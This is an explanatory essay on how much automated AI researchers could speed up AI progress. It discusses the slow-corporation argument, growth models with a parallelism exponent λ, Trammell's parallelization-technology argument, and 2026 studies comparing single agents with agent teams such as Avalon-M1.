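Researchers disagreed about how much more abundant labour could get out of the same chips. Extra labour could fix subtle bugs, catch experiments that test a misguided question, and stop a run as soon as its result was clear. One researcher thought that a few experiments probably provide most of the value, so choosing better ones might help a lot. Another replied that many people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Small experiments would benefit most, because most of the work in them is writing the code. But some methods work only at large scale. For example, training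 on human feedback helps GPT-3 but might not help the much smaller GPT-2.

The estimates also depended on how the interviewer asked. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) reports a geometric mean of 5 when researchers estimated the total speed-up directly and 14 when they estimated its sources separately. Forethought concedes that it found the five researchers through its own professional networks and that they probably represent people who expect rapid progress. The scenario also increases speed and copies together, so the answers don't show what either would achieve alone.

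### The slow-corporation argument

The essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses a thought experiment about slower researchers to estimate the effect of faster ones. Davidson and Houlden credit the idea to Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland. The essay compares three imaginary companies, each with a total of 10 million chip-years of computation.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
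|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | Mixed, as at a company that hires rapidly | The level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers do 50 years of thinking in one year. According to the essay, NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most about a tenth of its year. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar step, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and the essay's best guess is about twentyfold. Someone who expects SlowCorp to do very badly, but AutomatedCorp to do little better than NormalCorp, has to explain why the two steps differ.

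The essay allows for crowding by making the first increase in staff fivefold and the second 50-fold. The two increases are worth about the same if λ is 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second, since 5^0.7 is 3.1 and 50^0.3 is 3.2. On these assumptions, AutomatedCorp's extra staff are worth only a 3.2-fold increase in speed, so its 50-fold increase in speed contributes far more labour.

Experiments with a fixed running time would explain why slower thinking hurts research more than faster thinking helps it. If experiments take 20% of the time, thinking 50 times as slowly makes research 40 times as slow, while thinking 50 times as fast makes it only 4.6 times as fast. The essay sets aside such differences in running time. It answers claims of asymmetry in general by imagining aliens who think 50 times as slowly as we do. They could mistakenly doubt the value of thinking at our speed for the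 same reasons. Unless we know that we are close to a limit, we should expect a step up to be worth about as much as a step down. But AI companies can measure how long their researchers wait for experiments, so they don't have to treat this limit as unknown.

One reply to the essay says that much of SlowCorp's failure would come from how sudden the change was. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and too little time to finish a normal training run. A company that had always worked under those limits would have automated more of its experiments and learned to train large models in a day. Nobody knows how fast such a company would progress, so the comparison has no baseline.

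Another reply was that a thousand AI research groups might discover the same 20 insights 50 times, and that managing them might get disproportionately harder as their number grows. Its author thought a tenfold speed-up was more likely than a twentyfold one. The response was that even with a λ of 0.4, 50 times as many workers would be worth about a fivefold increase in speed, on top of the 50-fold increase that AutomatedCorp already has. The person who chose 0.4 called it about the harshest penalty they had heard of and believed it came from studies of software engineering.

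### Diminishing returns to parallel researchers

Researchers use growth models to study whether progress would keep accelerating if AI systems improved AI software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, illustrates this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper per month. After two months and two papers, software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish them in 1.5 months, and progress accelerates. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows.

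Two researchers write twice as many papers as one in this example, so λ is 1. With a λ of 0.8, they would write 1.74 papers per month and need 1.7 months for the three papers, so progress would still accelerate. With a λ of 0.4, they would write 1.32 per month and need 2.3 months, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

The real estimates already include part of this penalty. They are based on r, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. For image recognition, Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. After adjusting for better capabilities, a fixed stock of chips and other factors, Eth and Davidson arrived at roughly 0.5 to 2, and Davidson and Houlden use a median of 1.2. The number of human researchers was growing during the years these estimates cover, so any crowding among them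 lowered the measured r. Applying the estimates to AI researchers assumes that crowding gets no worse when there are far more of them than there are humans in any field.

Davidson and Houlden also calculate how much the first fully automated AI company would gain. Like the interviews, they assume 30 copies of each researcher at 30 times human speed. In their model, the initial rate of software progress is proportional to

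(s·N^λ)^α · C^(1−α),

where C is the computation for experiments and α measures the importance of thinking relative to experiments. They set α to 0.5 and λ to 0.6. Thirty times as many copies then make progress 30^0.3 = 2.8 times as fast, and 30 times the speed makes it 30^0.5 = 5.5 times as fast, for a combined factor of 15. If all 900 units of labour went into copies, the factor would be 7.7. If they all went into speed, it would be 30.

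They admit in a footnote that they know of no good evidence for the value of λ. Setting it to 0.4 would give a combined factor of 11, and setting it to 0.8 would give 21. This range is fairly small because half of the increase in labour, on a logarithmic scale, comes from speed. Their other methods, mostly based on asking researchers, gave factors between 5 and 28 for comparable systems. They chose a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8.

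How the formula handles experiments matters more for very fast thinkers. If experiments take 20% of the time, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 4.4 for a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast, close to the 5.5 from this model. At 900 times normal speed, Amdahl's law gives 5 and the model gives 30. In the model, more thought can always make up for scarce experiments to some degree, while under Amdahl's law a fixed series of experiments has to run regardless of how much thinking is done. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the model's assumption is important.

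They then simulate the years that follow and estimate a chance of about 60% that software improvements alone compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. The simulation converts every improvement, including faster thinking, into an equivalent number of parallel copies, so it can't show whether its results depend more on speed or on copies.

### Parallelization technology

Even a low exponent λ implies that enough workers could finish any job in any amount of time, however short. If λ is 0.4, about 630 billion engineers could do one engineer's year of work in ten minutes. Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. Trammell's example is engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. They would have to find, install and test improvements,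 probably in several rounds, and no number of engineers with today's tools could do that in ten minutes.

Trammell contrasts research with ordinary production. Twice the workers and machines can make twice as many robots by repeating the same work, but two teams that write the same paper have produced only one idea. Extra research effort therefore helps only if researchers can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. He calls the means of doing this parallelization technology. Examples would include an accurate simulator of a robot factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

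In his model, the effective amount of research is whichever is scarcer: the research inputs themselves, or the parallelization technology needed to use them. He thinks the inputs were usually scarcer in the past. Automation could reverse this by making researchers abundant, and the outcome would then depend on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth of research inputs, the conventional models remain correct, and progress accelerates as they predict.
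- If it grows more slowly than the inputs but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but later and more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

Trammell identifies two obstacles to parallel work in AI research. The first is the serial depth of experiments, since parts of a training run have to wait for earlier parts. Faster chips can shorten this sequence, while more chips only allow more sequences to run side by side. The second is coordination, because a million AI researchers have to find different things to work on and learn from each other's results. He expects AI systems to be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records. That might allow a large one-time increase in the number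 of researchers who can work together, but the number would still be finite.

Trammell doesn't estimate how quickly parallelization technology improves, so his model doesn't show which of these outcomes is likely. But it does weaken the inference from past growth, because even if r was well above 1 when research teams were small, it may not stay that high when the number of researchers grows a thousandfold.

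### Where a value for λ could come from

If a theorem shows that a problem needs a deep circuit, the problem will also take a team many steps, because the gates in a circuit exchange results without delay and the theorem allows any polynomial number of them. But a shallow circuit doesn't guarantee that a team can divide the problem, because the circuit may need far more gates than the team has members, and the members need time to communicate.

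The theorems also describe how depth grows with the size of the input to a fixed problem, but a research project has no fixed input, since a team may choose its next question only after seeing the results of its current experiment. The closest equivalent of circuit depth is the project's critical path, the longest chain of ideas, experiments and analyses in which each step depends on the one before. Someone replying to the slow-corporation argument suggested modelling technology this way, as a tree of dependent steps. The response was that a toy model would add little beyond what can be learned from how AI companies already work in parallel and from what economists have measured.

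Benchmarks of repeated sampling have a different weakness, which is that their scores mostly reflect the kind of question they contain. When each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a perfect checker is available, a hundred copies find a solution about 95 times sooner than one, which implies a λ close to 1. When a problem is a chain of steps that each depend on the one before, the copies save no time and λ is 0. The samples are also generated independently, whereas colleagues can tell each other which approaches have failed. That might raise λ, but colleagues can also persuade each other to pursue the same bad idea.

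Human teams are also an uncertain guide to λ for AI researchers, which could be higher or lower than for people. AI systems could communicate better than people do, and copies of a model may not need the years of training or the time in meetings that people need. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to make AI teams more diverse eventually, but he considers today's lack of diversity a severe limitation.

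The history of science doesn't settle the matter either, because the same data fit two explanations. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, a commenter used four lists of important advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably grew by about as much, which would mean that the extra scientists achieved almost nothing. A physicist replied that the easy discoveries had been made first. The earliest graphene experiments were fairly simple, but later ones needed several layers stacked with extreme precision.

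An experiment could separate them by holding the difficulty of the problem constant. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could then see how many agents it takes before they start to duplicate work, and how better coordination tools change that number.

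### Teams of different sizes on the same problem

Several studies from 2026 come close to Trammell's experiment, though with small teams. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared four parallel agents with a single agent on four tasks. The parallel agents did better on three tasks, including a contest problem called AHC014, where their average best score was 21% higher. They did no better on nanochat-autoresearch, which appears to be the task closest to the one Trammell suggests. Progress flattened out even when agents communicated. One communicating team gained only 1.4% when it continued its sessions for 30 more proposals per agent.

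Duplicated work is one reason for such small gains. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that shared notes and past attempts while working on the software library libexpat. Within 13 minutes, two of them had each built the same two features. They noticed and recorded the first overlap. One agent then posted a note claiming its next direction, but the other would have seen the claim only by rereading that note.

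Dividing up the directions in advance seems to help. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) used several AI researchers to speed up small programs for graphics processors. Across seven combinations of task and model, teams that shared their experience and had specialized roles produced programs that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those of independent researchers, and 1.3% to 33.9% less time than those of teams that only shared experience. The larger maximum in the second comparison implies that, in at least one case, sharing experience without roles produced slower programs than working independently.

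A constant λ may also give the curve the wrong shape. In software development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that output per agent first rose and then fell as the team grew, while the formula has it falling from the second agent on. On an artificial cooperation task with older models, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that going from 10 to 20 agents generally raised total output but lowered efficiency per agent, from 44.6% to 18.4% for OpenAI's o3.

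The most detailed comparison is in *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in organizations. In each one, a lead agent hires up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. The agents share files and a message board, and training rewards the organization as a whole. The tests included EdgeBench, whose open-ended research and engineering problems run for up to 12 hours.

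| Maximum number of specialists | EdgeBench | IMO-ProofBench Advanced (mathematical proofs) | JobBench (professional work) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 23.8% | 21.4% | 48.3% |
| 2 | 19.2% | 43.7% | 30.3% | 46.1% |
| 4 | 19.8% | 45.2% | 34.2% | 47.2% |
| 8 | 18.1% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 41.6% |

JobBench was the only benchmark where scores kept improving up to eight specialists. On EdgeBench, the single agent led at first because the organizations had to hire and plan. Organizations with two or four specialists overtook it after about 0.4 hours but finished only 0.7 and 1.3 points ahead, respectively. Zarov and colleagues ran 49 tasks four times at each size and advise caution about such small differences.

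Larger teams use more computation, so higher scores alone don't show that teamwork helps. Zarov and colleagues therefore forced a single agent to write as many tokens as an organization with eight specialists. On the benchmarks where the organization had beaten the ordinary single agent, this recovered about four-fifths of the gain. Running eight independent agents and choosing among their answers gave a similar average score. The organization's main advantage was speed. It took about a third as long as the single long chain and just over half as long as the independent agents.

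This gives a very rough estimate of λ. If nine agents do in a third of the time what one agent does alone, then 9^λ = 3 and λ is 0.5. The estimate depends on a single agent that had to keep working after it would otherwise have submitted, which may have wasted many of its tokens. It also averages over 12 benchmarks whose tasks are mostly much shorter than research, and on EdgeBench the same nine agents ended up no better than one.

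The study also gives some evidence that agents can learn to work in parallel. On 12 of 16 benchmarks, the trained model did better as an organization of nine than alone, while two models without this training did worse on 12 of the 16 in the same set-up. In Trammell's terms, such training is parallelization technology.

According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI had around 10,000 agents running at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Without a smaller group's run on the same problem for comparison, we can't tell how much the additional agents contributed.
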